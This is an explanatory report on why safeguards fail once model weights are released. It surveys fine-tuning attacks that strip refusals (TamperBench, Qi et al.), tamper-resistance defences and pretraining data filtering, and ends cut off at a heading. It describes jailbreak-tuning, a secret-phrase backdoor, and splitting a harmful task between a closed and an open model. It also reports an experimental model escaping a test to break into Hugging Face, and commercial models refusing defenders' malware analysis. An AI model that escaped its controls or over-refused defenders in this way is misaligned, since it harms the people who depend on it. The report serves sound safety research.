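# Why safeguards on AI outputs may not protect open-weight models, and how models can be combined for misuse

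## What open-weight models are and where AI safeguards sit

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or authorises, and people use it through an app, a website or a programming interface. The large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants can be either kind. Developers try to prevent misuse mainly by training models to decline harmful requests and by running separate programs that block harmful answers. Whether these safeguards still work after a model's weights are published is a separate question from whether they stop people from using a closed model to make an open one more dangerous, and the evidence for each is different.

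### Weights, and what publishing them allows

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers in that calculation. Training starts from arbitrary numbers and adjusts them slightly after each batch of text to improve the predictions. The weights stay fixed once training ends. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes them as the final values that determine how a model interprets its input and produces its output. A model's grammar, programming skill and tendency to decline certain requests are all spread through the same weights, so there is no separate set of rules that a developer could lock.

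A model's weights are stored as a set of large files. In early November 2026, the Beijing developer Moonshot AI put the files for its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Even when rounded more coarsely, to half a byte each, they need about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a consumer graphics card can hold, according to a Chinese technology report, IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

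Anyone who has the model's files can run it on their own or rented machines with no link to the developer, examine its internal workings, alter its weights and pass the result on. Licences set some formal limits. Moonshot's permits use, modification and redistribution, but a firm that sells the model to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo comes with a free licence and an acceptable use policy, according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026). A licence gives the developer grounds for a complaint, but the developer still can't see what happens on someone else's computer. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk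 Management* that nobody can centrally monitor or moderate an open-weight model.

Running a large model takes much more hardware than downloading it. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.56 terabytes in its compressed form, and one recommended set-up calls for 64 or more specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026). Most people who could download it could not run it at home. Smaller models are easier to run, and they make up most downloads. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date and those with more than 100 billion for 1%, according to Hugging Face figures in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Open-weight models range from ones that fit on a phone to ones that need a small data centre, so the number of people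 who could misuse a given model depends partly on how much hardware it needs.

### Open-weight is not open-source

News coverage often calls open-weight models "open source". Peter Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (2026), describes this label as imprecise shorthand because developers don't usually release the training data or code. The confusion goes back at least to February 2023, when Meta released the weights of its LLaMa model and the code for running it. The Open Source Initiative objected to the label because the licence prohibited commercial reuse, according to PBS's *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI*.

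In 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a definition of open-source AI. Fierce Network's *Open-weight AI vs. open-source AI* summarises its four freedoms: anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking, study how it works, modify it and share it. Studying a model takes more than its weights, so the Initiative also looks for the training code and, where the law allows, the training dataset. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the account of its data that the definition requires. Unlike most developers, a Swiss public consortium released weights, data and training code together.

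The security writer Bruce Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, called the Open Source Initiative's definition terrible because it allows secret training data, and he considers the data a neural network's source code. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* calls this view a misunderstanding, on the ground that nobody programs an AI system the way they program ordinary software. The dispute hardly matters for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and change a model. It matters more for checking a model, because without the training data outsiders struggle to establish what the model learned or whether its developer left dangerous material out of the data.

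### Who publishes weights

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Anews names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai. In September 2026, Mozilla named Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 as the leading models, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro has since overtaken K3. Xiaomi and Tencent also publish weights, and Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (2026) lists models from both among the most heavily used on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models.

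American companies are releasing open-weight models again. Amazon (2026) released Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December. It compared Ergo with other open-weight models, including Meta's Muse Spark Open, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Inkling 2 Small from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral Large 4 from the French company Mistral. The comparison also included closed frontier models, which are among the most capable available at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Hugging Face estimates that the best open models reach similar scores on some tests two to five months after the closed ones, as reported in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

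A company can have both open-weight and closed models. OpenAI keeps GPT-6 Astra closed but has published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month by Casper and colleagues' count. A closed model can also become open. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own servers on 23 October 2026 and published the weights twelve days later, Metro Libre reported. Moonshot could see every request during those twelve days, but since then it has seen only the requests sent to its own service.

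### One harmful request, layer by layer

Closed services use safeguards against harmful requests, such as one for a program that would break into a company's network. Services differ, but Casper and colleagues describe the usual safeguards as training, automated filters, checks on customers, monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies.

The first safeguards apply to the account, before any request arrives. The provider can ask who the customer is, a practice called "know your customer" that the AI industry borrowed from banking. It can also give different people different levels of access. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, told Hall that some providers offer special access to researchers working on defensive security, and that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

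Next, a separate program called an input filter classifies the request and can block it before it reaches the model. If the request is worded innocently enough to pass, the model may still refuse it because of refusal training, which makes a model decline harmful requests. This training makes a refusal the most likely continuation of text like the request, rather than giving the model a list to check, so an unusual wording can sometimes produce a different continuation. Such wordings are called jailbreaks.

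If the model does write the program, an output filter checks the answer and can block it. This filter can catch what the input filter missed, because intrusion code is recognizable however the request was worded. The provider can also log the exchange, search its logs for patterns across many conversations, and suspend the account. It can fix the system afterwards, too. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues observe that OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, because it cannot recall the downloaded copies.

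| Layer | What it acts on | Where it lies | Does it come with the download? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks | The customer | Provider's servers | No |
| Input filter | The request | Provider's servers | Only if the developer publishes it as a separate program |
| Refusal training | The model's own behaviour | The weights | Yes |
| Output filter | The answer | Provider's servers | Only if the developer publishes it as a separate program |
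| Logging and suspension | The customer's record | Provider's servers | No |

When a developer releases a model's weights, four of the five layers stay on the provider's servers. The developer can publish filters with the weights, which Casper and colleagues consider valuable for people who want them, but anyone who runs the model can leave them out. A company that hosts an open-weight model can add its own layers, as can Amazon, which sells access to models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot on its cloud platform. These layers only affect that host's customers, so someone who intends harm can use another host or run the model themselves. Users who download a model also control the software that makes it an AI agent, able to run code and use files. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Hall that safety increasingly depends on this surrounding system, such as the permissions an agent receives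 and the isolated environment in which it works.

These layers can also block legitimate work. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. Hall reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions made them refuse to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model. A defender's request can look much like an attacker's, so a safeguard that relies only on the text will sometimes block the defender.

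Refusal training and the filters are output-level safeguards, which block harmful answers but leave the model's ability to produce them in place. They include input filters, which stop the answer before the model writes it. Account checks and suspension are a different kind of safeguard because they act on the person. A third kind removes the ability itself. According to Metro Libre, Moonshot took cybersecurity data out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and says that the published model solves 81% of the problems in one of its internal security tests, against 90.5% for an unrestricted version. Removing the data leaves the model less able to give a harmful answer, even when it does not refuse.

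### Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. As in the original training, the model's predictions are compared with examples, and its weights are adjusted to reduce the difference. Fine-tuning needs far less data and computing power than the original training because it only has to shift abilities the model already has. Refusal training is usually a form of fine-tuning on examples that pair harmful requests with refusals, so further fine-tuning can change the behavior it produced.

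Most fine-tuning has nothing to do with misuse. For example, Tech.eu reports that researchers in Lausanne worked with the Red Cross on an open medical model tuned to the Red Cross's humanitarian guidelines. Fine-tuned models are called derivative models, a term that also covers merged, compressed or otherwise altered models. 凤凰网 reports more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen alone. Some closed services also offer fine-tuning, but the provider runs the training, can inspect the data the customer sends and keeps the altered model on its own servers.

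Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Someone puts many questions to the stronger model, collects its answers and trains the weaker model to produce similar ones. When the weaker model is already a finished model, distillation is a kind of fine-tuning in which the training examples come from another model. Distillation doesn't require the stronger model's weights, so it can be done with a closed model that people can only query.

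### Two separate claims

Two claims about safeguards and open weights are easily confused. One is that an open-weight model loses its own safeguards. Safeguards that run on the provider's servers don't come with the downloaded model, and its trained refusals are stored in weights that anyone can change. This claim concerns a single model and would hold even if no closed model existed. To refute it, a developer would have to build a protection into the weights that survives any changes a determined user has the resources to make.

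A closed model can make an open-weight model more dangerous even when the closed model's safeguards work perfectly. A closed model that never gives a harmful answer still gives harmless ones, which a person could misuse in two ways. The person could split a harmful task, giving the harmless parts to the closed model and the rest to a weaker open-weight model that does not refuse. Or they could train the open-weight model on the closed model's harmless answers, in the hope that it also gets better at a harmful task. Output-level safeguards would stop neither method, because each answer from the closed model is harmless on its own. The provider's logs might in principle show a suspicious pattern across answers.

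Such a route exists, but it may not give anyone much help. To find out, researchers would need to measure what the open model can do alone, what it can do with the closed model's help, and how much of the difference the user could have got from a textbook or another open model.

The claim that closed models can help open models cause harm depends on the claim that open models can lose their safeguards. A closed model's help matters only if the open model carries out the harmful step, so the open model's own refusals must be weak, missing or removable. But an open model can lose its safeguards without help from any other model. A protection that stayed in the weights under attack would therefore address the concern about lost safeguards and reduce the concern about help from closed models. A flawless output filter on a closed model would not address either concern.

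## Why refusal training and output filters fail after weights are released

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control over how people run it. This loss of control is the basis of an argument that output-level safeguards can't protect an open-weight model. It has four premises:

1. Whoever runs the model can leave out the external filters.
2. The model's trained refusals lie in weights that the user can change.
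3. Nobody monitors the model's use centrally.
4. Nobody can recall the copies.

If a user can leave out the filters and train away the refusals, output-level safeguards can't stop that user from getting any harmful answer the model can give. Without monitoring, the developer probably won't find out, and without recall, it couldn't undo the release if it did. Casper and colleagues put forward all four premises in their review. The premises about filters, monitoring and recall follow almost directly from the user having a copy of the weights, though each needs a qualification. Experiments are needed to show how easily refusals can be trained away.

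### Filters, monitoring and recall

A model doesn't need an output filter to generate text, and Casper and colleagues call such filters trivial to disable. Users can just as easily leave out the filters that Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have published alongside their open-weight models. Labels on AI-generated content have the same weakness. A closed service can put a hidden mark in everything its model produces, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that someone running an open-weight model can skip the marking step, or fine-tune away a mark that the developer built into the weights.

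The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review, notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. Refusals and default filters therefore still stop some people, such as those who use an open-weight model through an app someone else set up. The argument that these safeguards fail after release is about highly motivated users.

Monitoring fails because no requests reach the developer. Tse and colleagues explain that the developer can't see who deploys the model, spot patterns of abuse or trace a harmful use back to its source. Closed providers do see requests and answers, but they have only a narrow view of what customers do with them.

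Poor visibility also makes the record of past harm hard to interpret. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for advanced open-weight models, notes that widespread catastrophic misuse has not happened so far and warns against taking this as evidence of safety. The warning is fair for small-scale misuse, which could easily go uncounted. But a catastrophe would be hard to miss, so the absence of one is some evidence about the safety of the models released so far, though not much about the safety of more capable ones.

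Developers can't make an open-weight model closed again. Repositories can delete the files and hosts can stop serving the model, which makes it much harder to get, but Casper and colleagues see no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. A version that fixes a flaw helps only those who choose to install it, and someone who was exploiting the flaw would keep the old version.

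Tse and colleagues add that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes expertise as well as hardware, so they expect misuse at the frontier mainly from well-resourced groups. Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, produced their framework jointly with Z.ai, which itself releases open-weight models, the GLM series. The need for expertise may be less of a barrier than it seems, because one skilled person can alter a model and share it with others, who then need only the hardware to run it.

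### Why refusals are easier to remove than knowledge

A language model picks up most of its knowledge during its original training, from trillions of tokens of text, some of it harmful. Refusal training comes afterwards and uses far fewer examples. It mostly changes how the model responds to requests it could often already answer, so undoing it only requires changing those responses again. Casper and colleagues note that making a model forget a subject is much harder.

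Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo a model's refusals. They fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its servers. They tested each model before and after on 330 harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The share of requests to which GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers with the worst rating rose from 1.8% to 91.8% after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. Fine-tuning on only ten examples cost less than $0.20 and made it respond to nearly any harmful request.

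The altered models also complied with kinds of request that the training examples didn't cover. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the same researchers, takes this as a sign that the fine-tuning exposed behaviour that the refusals had blocked, rather than adding new behaviour.

The more surprising finding that harmless fine-tuning also weakens refusals comes from the same 2023 paper. Qi and colleagues trained both models on a public collection of everyday instructions and helpful answers, the kind developers use to make a model more useful. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with only 100 examples from the same collection.

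| Experiment | Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.3% | 63.6% |

The two teams' percentages aren't directly comparable, because Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the worst rating, while Guo and colleagues counted every answer that their judge called unsafe and also trained more aggressively. In both experiments, though, harmful answers became more common after fine-tuning. Extra refusal training beforehand didn't prevent this. After Guo's team trained Llama on about 10,000 additional safety examples, it complied with none of the test requests, but training it on 100 harmless examples then raised its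 compliance to 59.6%.

Qi and colleagues suggested two reasons why training on harmless examples weakens refusal. The model might forget part of its refusal training while it learns something else, or training it to be helpful might work against training it to decline. Other researchers blamed a minority of unusual examples that push the weights in a direction that conflicts with refusal. Guo and colleagues tested this by training on the harmless examples with the least conflict, and compliance still rose above 52%. Conflict made the damage worse in most of their comparisons, but it isn't necessary for damage to occur.

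A model processes text through a series of layers. In the explanation from Guo's team, the early and middle layers detect that a request is harmful, and the last few determine whether the model refuses or answers. To test this, the team copied the internal state of the last layer from the original model into the fine-tuned one, for the same harmful request. This restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal originally had over compliance when the model selected its first word. Copying in the other direction removed the lead entirely. Fine-tuning had therefore left the recognition of harm intact but changed its effect on the output.

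The team also measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. For each example they took the gradient $g$, which gives the change in the log-probability of the correct response for a small change in each weight. They averaged these into a matrix,

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top},$$

whose largest eigenvalue is the sensitivity in the worst direction. For refusals, the single most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the sensitivity they measured, against 27% for answering science questions. So refusal depends on a narrower set of directions in the weights. After harmless fine-tuning, the worst-direction sensitivity in one part of the last layer grew 11.2 times for refusals and only 1.2 times for the science questions. The team reads this as the reason that refusals collapse while knowledge mostly survives. But they measured the increase after the collapse,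 so it could be a by-product. The copying experiment is better evidence of where the change takes place.

The models also lost some knowledge. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by about a fifth after the 100 examples, from 68.6% to 55.0%. Qwen lost only about 6% of its score, but its refusals collapsed almost as badly as Llama's, so Qwen is the clearer example of refusals failing without a large loss of knowledge.

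Lighter fine-tuning weakens refusals less at first. With LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, Llama's compliance was 2.4% after 100 harmless examples but 44.8% after 5,000. *RefusalGuard* (2026), a paper on a method for preserving refusals, reports that LoRA training on school maths problems weakens refusals substantially, though less than training on harmful data does.

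A developer who accidentally breaks a model's refusals can repair them with little additional training. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring compliance back to zero after the 100-example training, and 50 after the 5,000-example training. This is useful to a company that adapts a model for its customers and checks whether the refusals still work, but it doesn't stop someone who wants the refusals gone. The experiments covered only models of seven and eight billion parameters, and the researchers leave open whether much larger ones behave the same way.

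### Deliberate tampering: TamperBench

Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and someone who wants to remove them will pick the most effective method available. Dozens of research groups have proposed ways to make models resist such attempts. Casper and colleagues found that developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, while in other teams' tests the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps. An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome even a defence that lasts thousands of steps.

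*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a standard way to test models and defences against the same attacks. (Stephen Casper co-wrote both papers, so they aren't independent.) It tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to about eight billion parameters, against nine kinds of tampering. Two were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, six were fine-tuning on harmful data in different forms, and one altered the model's internal states as it ran, without changing the weights.

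For each pairing of model and attack, the team searched 40 configurations and kept the most harmful one that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, by no more than 10%. Without this limit, some attacks removed the model's refusals but also badly damaged its abilities. Qwen3-8B's score, for example, fell from 59% to 18%, and a model that impaired may be of little use even if it complies with every request.

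The measure of harm was StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with a method for scoring answers from 0 to 1. A language model judges whether each answer complies, how specific it is and how convincing it sounds, and the method combines these judgments into a score. Vague answers score lower than detailed ones, so a score of 0.74 does not mean that the model complied with 74% of requests.

Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 after the attack that worked best on it. The undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Building a jailbreak into the fine-tuning examples was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Plain harmful fine-tuning came close, at 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA, so an attacker wouldn't need the most effective method. Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores,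 but by less.

Some of the final scores owe more to a weak start than to the attack. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before anyone tampered with it.

#### Models with added defences

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had already hardened. One of these defences, CRL, made harmless fine-tuning less damaging, with an average score afterwards of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. It made almost no difference against deliberate attacks, where the worst score was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. Another defence, TAR, which simulates tampering during training, lowered the worst score by 0.12. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of this loss came from answers in the wrong format, but more lenient marking raised the score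 only to 24%, still far below the others.

Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to each of three models. Four of the defences left the average harmfulness score under malicious attack within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others cut the Llama models' exam scores from around 40% to below 10%, yet these damaged models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness on average after an attack. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

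The team suspected that some defences had been designed for milder threats, so it tuned two of them to resist a much weaker attack. One of these, Booster, lowered Qwen3-8B's score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every tuned version still scored at least 0.82. Such a defence may be worth having against careless or half-hearted tampering, but developers have little reason to expect refusals to survive a serious attempt.

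#### What the score leaves out

TamperBench measures how well refusals last. It doesn't measure how much harm a model could do without them, because a model can comply with a dangerous request without being competent at the task. The StrongREJECT judge scores whether an answer is specific and convincing, and a wrong answer can be both. TamperBench didn't test whether the instructions worked or compare them with what a person could have found in a library. The 10% limit excludes models that have lost their general abilities, but a good score on a general exam doesn't establish that a model can guide someone through difficult laboratory work or break into a defended network.

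After tampering, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 under malicious attack, and the eight-billion-parameter one averaged 0.84. The two refused about equally often. The smaller model scored lower because its answers were less specific and less convincing, not because it was more resistant.

The exact numbers also depend on the judge. Hossain and colleagues repeated the scoring with a different program, which gave lower scores overall and rated TAR much more favorably, with an average of 0.41 under malicious attack compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. The broad patterns held under both judges, but the figure of 0.74 itself doesn't mean much.

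The team ran only a preliminary test on larger models. Harmful LoRA training took Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, both higher than the eight-billion-parameter models from the same families. These results don't suggest that size protects refusals, though Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 times as many as the Llama model. The team also didn't test models whose developers had tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of them, which is a different kind of protection.

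Developers could fill some of these gaps, since they have the largest models and the hardware to test them, but they seldom publish such tests. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for the ten most downloaded model families released between January and October 2025. Only OpenAI's, for gpt-oss, reported results from the developer tampering with its own model before release. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering. The review acknowledges that developers may do more than they document. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning, because people can tamper with the model after its release. By that standard, most of these ten families were released without a published worst-case assessment.

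### Closed models lose their safeguards too

One reply is that closed models aren't safe either. People jailbreak them, and customers can change some of them through the providers' fine-tuning services, as Qi and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023), an article by one of the researchers, reports that the open and closed models they tested took similar cost and effort to change. It concludes that a closed model with a fine-tuning service has risks closer to those of an open model. The researchers advised policymakers to focus less on whether a model is open or closed and more on how people can use and change it.

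Keeping the weights secret doesn't by itself protect refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) accepts this, but argues that when the weights are public, removing safeguards costs far less and can't be undone. Evidence from 2023 casts doubt on the claim about cost. Removing safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, cost less than $0.20, while another team, whose work the MAIAM paper cites, spent up to $200 on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model. These prices and models are old, and an attacker using a closed service today may face checks that didn't exist then.

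The more important difference is that releasing weights is irreversible. A closed provider can inspect the training data a customer sends, mix in safety examples, test the resulting model and keep its output filter running. None of these measures worked perfectly in 2023. OpenAI's checks on training data flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. Mixing in 100 safety examples reduced the rate of worst-rated answers from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. Qi and colleagues also trained a model to comply only when a request contained a secret phrase. It gave worst-rated answers to 63.3% of test requests with the phrase but only 4.2% of those without it, so it would probably have passed a routine safety test.

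But a provider can improve a weak check later. It can also suspend the customer, delete the altered model or stop offering fine-tuning, and each step takes effect for everyone who relies on its servers. It can also train the next version to resist a known jailbreak. Qi's team told OpenAI about its results before publishing them, so the company had a chance to change its service. Meta could have used the same findings in its next model, but it could do nothing about the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded.

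## Safeguards built into the weights: data filtering and tamper-resistant training

Developers who want a safeguard to survive release have to build it into the weights in a form that fine-tuning can't easily undo. One approach, data filtering, removes text on a dangerous subject before training so that the model never learns the subject. Another, tamper-resistant training, modifies a finished model so that later fine-tuning restores harmful behaviour only slowly. Filtering has the better record so far, but even a well-filtered model can use dangerous information that someone gives it.

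### Filtering in Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, using filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. The filtering was meant to keep out biology relevant to weapons. The team measured the models' knowledge of this biology by proxy, using a public set of multiple-choice questions on closely related but harmless material.

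The filter had up to two steps. First, a program checked every document against a list of technical terms and kept those containing fewer than two, about 92% of the main collection. A small language model, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, could then classify the remaining documents as ones to keep or discard. The team estimates that this second step used 0.83% of the computing power that went into training the main model.

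The filter had a strict version and a mild one. Both discarded every document in the main collection that the word list caught, 8.42% of the total. In the last stage of training, which uses a smaller and more specialised collection, the strict version again discarded everything the list caught (9.36%), while the mild one used the small model to decide and discarded 4.96%. Much of the discarded text was probably harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts the small model's recall at 98% and its precision at 44%, meaning that it catches nearly all the hazardous documents, but more than half of what it flags is not hazardous.

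It is hard to test whether a model lacks knowledge, because it can answer some multiple-choice questions correctly without knowing the subject. On the original question set, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a second test, in which the model rates each answer separately without seeing the others. On that test, models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version they scored below the unfiltered model, though not as low as models with circuit breaking, a defence that developers add after the original training. Filtering didn't noticeably lower scores for common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

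More importantly, the filtered models resisted fine-tuning on the removed subject more than ten times as long as models with defences added after training. This fine-tuning ran for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Harmless fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Directly manipulating the filtered models' internal states raised their multiple-choice scores but not their scores on the other test, so the researchers suspect that the models had learned a trick for answering multiple-choice questions and hadn't recovered any knowledge of biology.

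O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large number. Anyone with the equipment and skill for 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more, and the team's own attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. They think the difficulty of finding suitable training text is a more promising obstacle. The public question set and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and collecting truly dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise. But nobody knows how good such a collection must be for an attack to work, and Casper and colleagues leave open whether a shortage of data would hinder attackers.

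There are other reasons for caution. The 10,000-step figure comes from the team that built the models, and a different attack might do better. The models were weaker than others of their size. The team stopped training them once they could answer half of the original proxy questions, and didn't turn them into chatbots.

### Ignorance compared with suppression, and the effect of scale

Shilov and colleagues got a similar result with a much smaller model (254 million parameters), which they trained on Wikipedia without its biology articles. They then trained it on biology text and measured how much text it needed to catch up with a model that had learned biology in the normal way.

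| How the model came to lack biology | Biology text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |

Unlearning is further training meant to remove a finished model's knowledge of a subject. The model trained without biology text needed about seven times as much text to recover biology knowledge as the one that had learned biology and then unlearned it. Both models did recover it, so filtering only caused a delay in this experiment.

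A delay that shrank as models got larger would be of little use for frontier models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found the opposite trend. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. For each filtered model they worked out how much computing power an unfiltered one would need to predict medical text equally well. If training the filtered model takes $C$ and the unfiltered model needs only $C_0$ to match it, the slowdown is

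$$S = \frac{C}{C_0}.$$

For the largest model, discarding whole documents gave about a 30-fold slowdown, while removing individual tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. Both figures grew with model size. Filtering by token works better because a document on another subject can contain a couple of sentences of medicine, and a medical document can contain a lot of harmless text. A filter that has to keep or discard the whole document will either let the medical text through or lose the harmless text.

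The largest models trained on filtered data scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. Rathi and Radford found that models with token-level filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, which counters the common worry that a model needs to know a subject to recognise and refuse questions about it.

The trend is encouraging, but the experiment covered a narrow range. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the largest model tested. Medicine is also a broad subject with its own vocabulary, which may make it easier to filter than a small set of dangerous techniques.

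### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI got less encouraging results with a much more capable model. For gpt-oss, it reused GPT-4o's filters for hazardous material and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) checked whether the cut had made a difference by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that did about as well on general tests but had no such cut in its training data. With refusals trained out of both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

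In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues discarded nearly everything they could find on their subject, while OpenAI kept half of its biology data. Another experiment by Shilov and colleagues suggests how much this difference matters. They trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish. This worked when the filter caught every Spanish story, but the model's Spanish improved quickly once even a few slipped through.

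OpenAI's comparison also gives little evidence about the filters for hazardous material, because the difference that Wallace and colleagues describe between the two models' data is the halving. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment either. The models in *Deep Ignorance* shared an architecture and an amount of training and differed in their data, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in many ways that OpenAI hasn't published.

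The two teams also tested different abilities. O'Brien and colleagues mostly tested factual knowledge, while OpenAI's tests included finding mistakes in laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment had failed. A capable model might do some of this troubleshooting by reasoning from ordinary biology, which no developer would want to filter out. If so, filtering would be less effective against the kind of help that matters most. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody can yet predict when a model will develop a dangerous ability from harmless data, or whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need stricter filters.

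Any of these could explain the result, and the published information isn't enough to tell which. Casper and colleagues note that developers seldom document how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to filter it. On the available evidence, the gpt-oss result is a good reason to doubt light filtering but a weak reason to doubt thorough filtering.

Wallace and colleagues also found this result somewhat reassuring, because if removing half the biology data made so little difference, an attacker might not gain much quickly by adding biology data back.

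### What a filter can't separate

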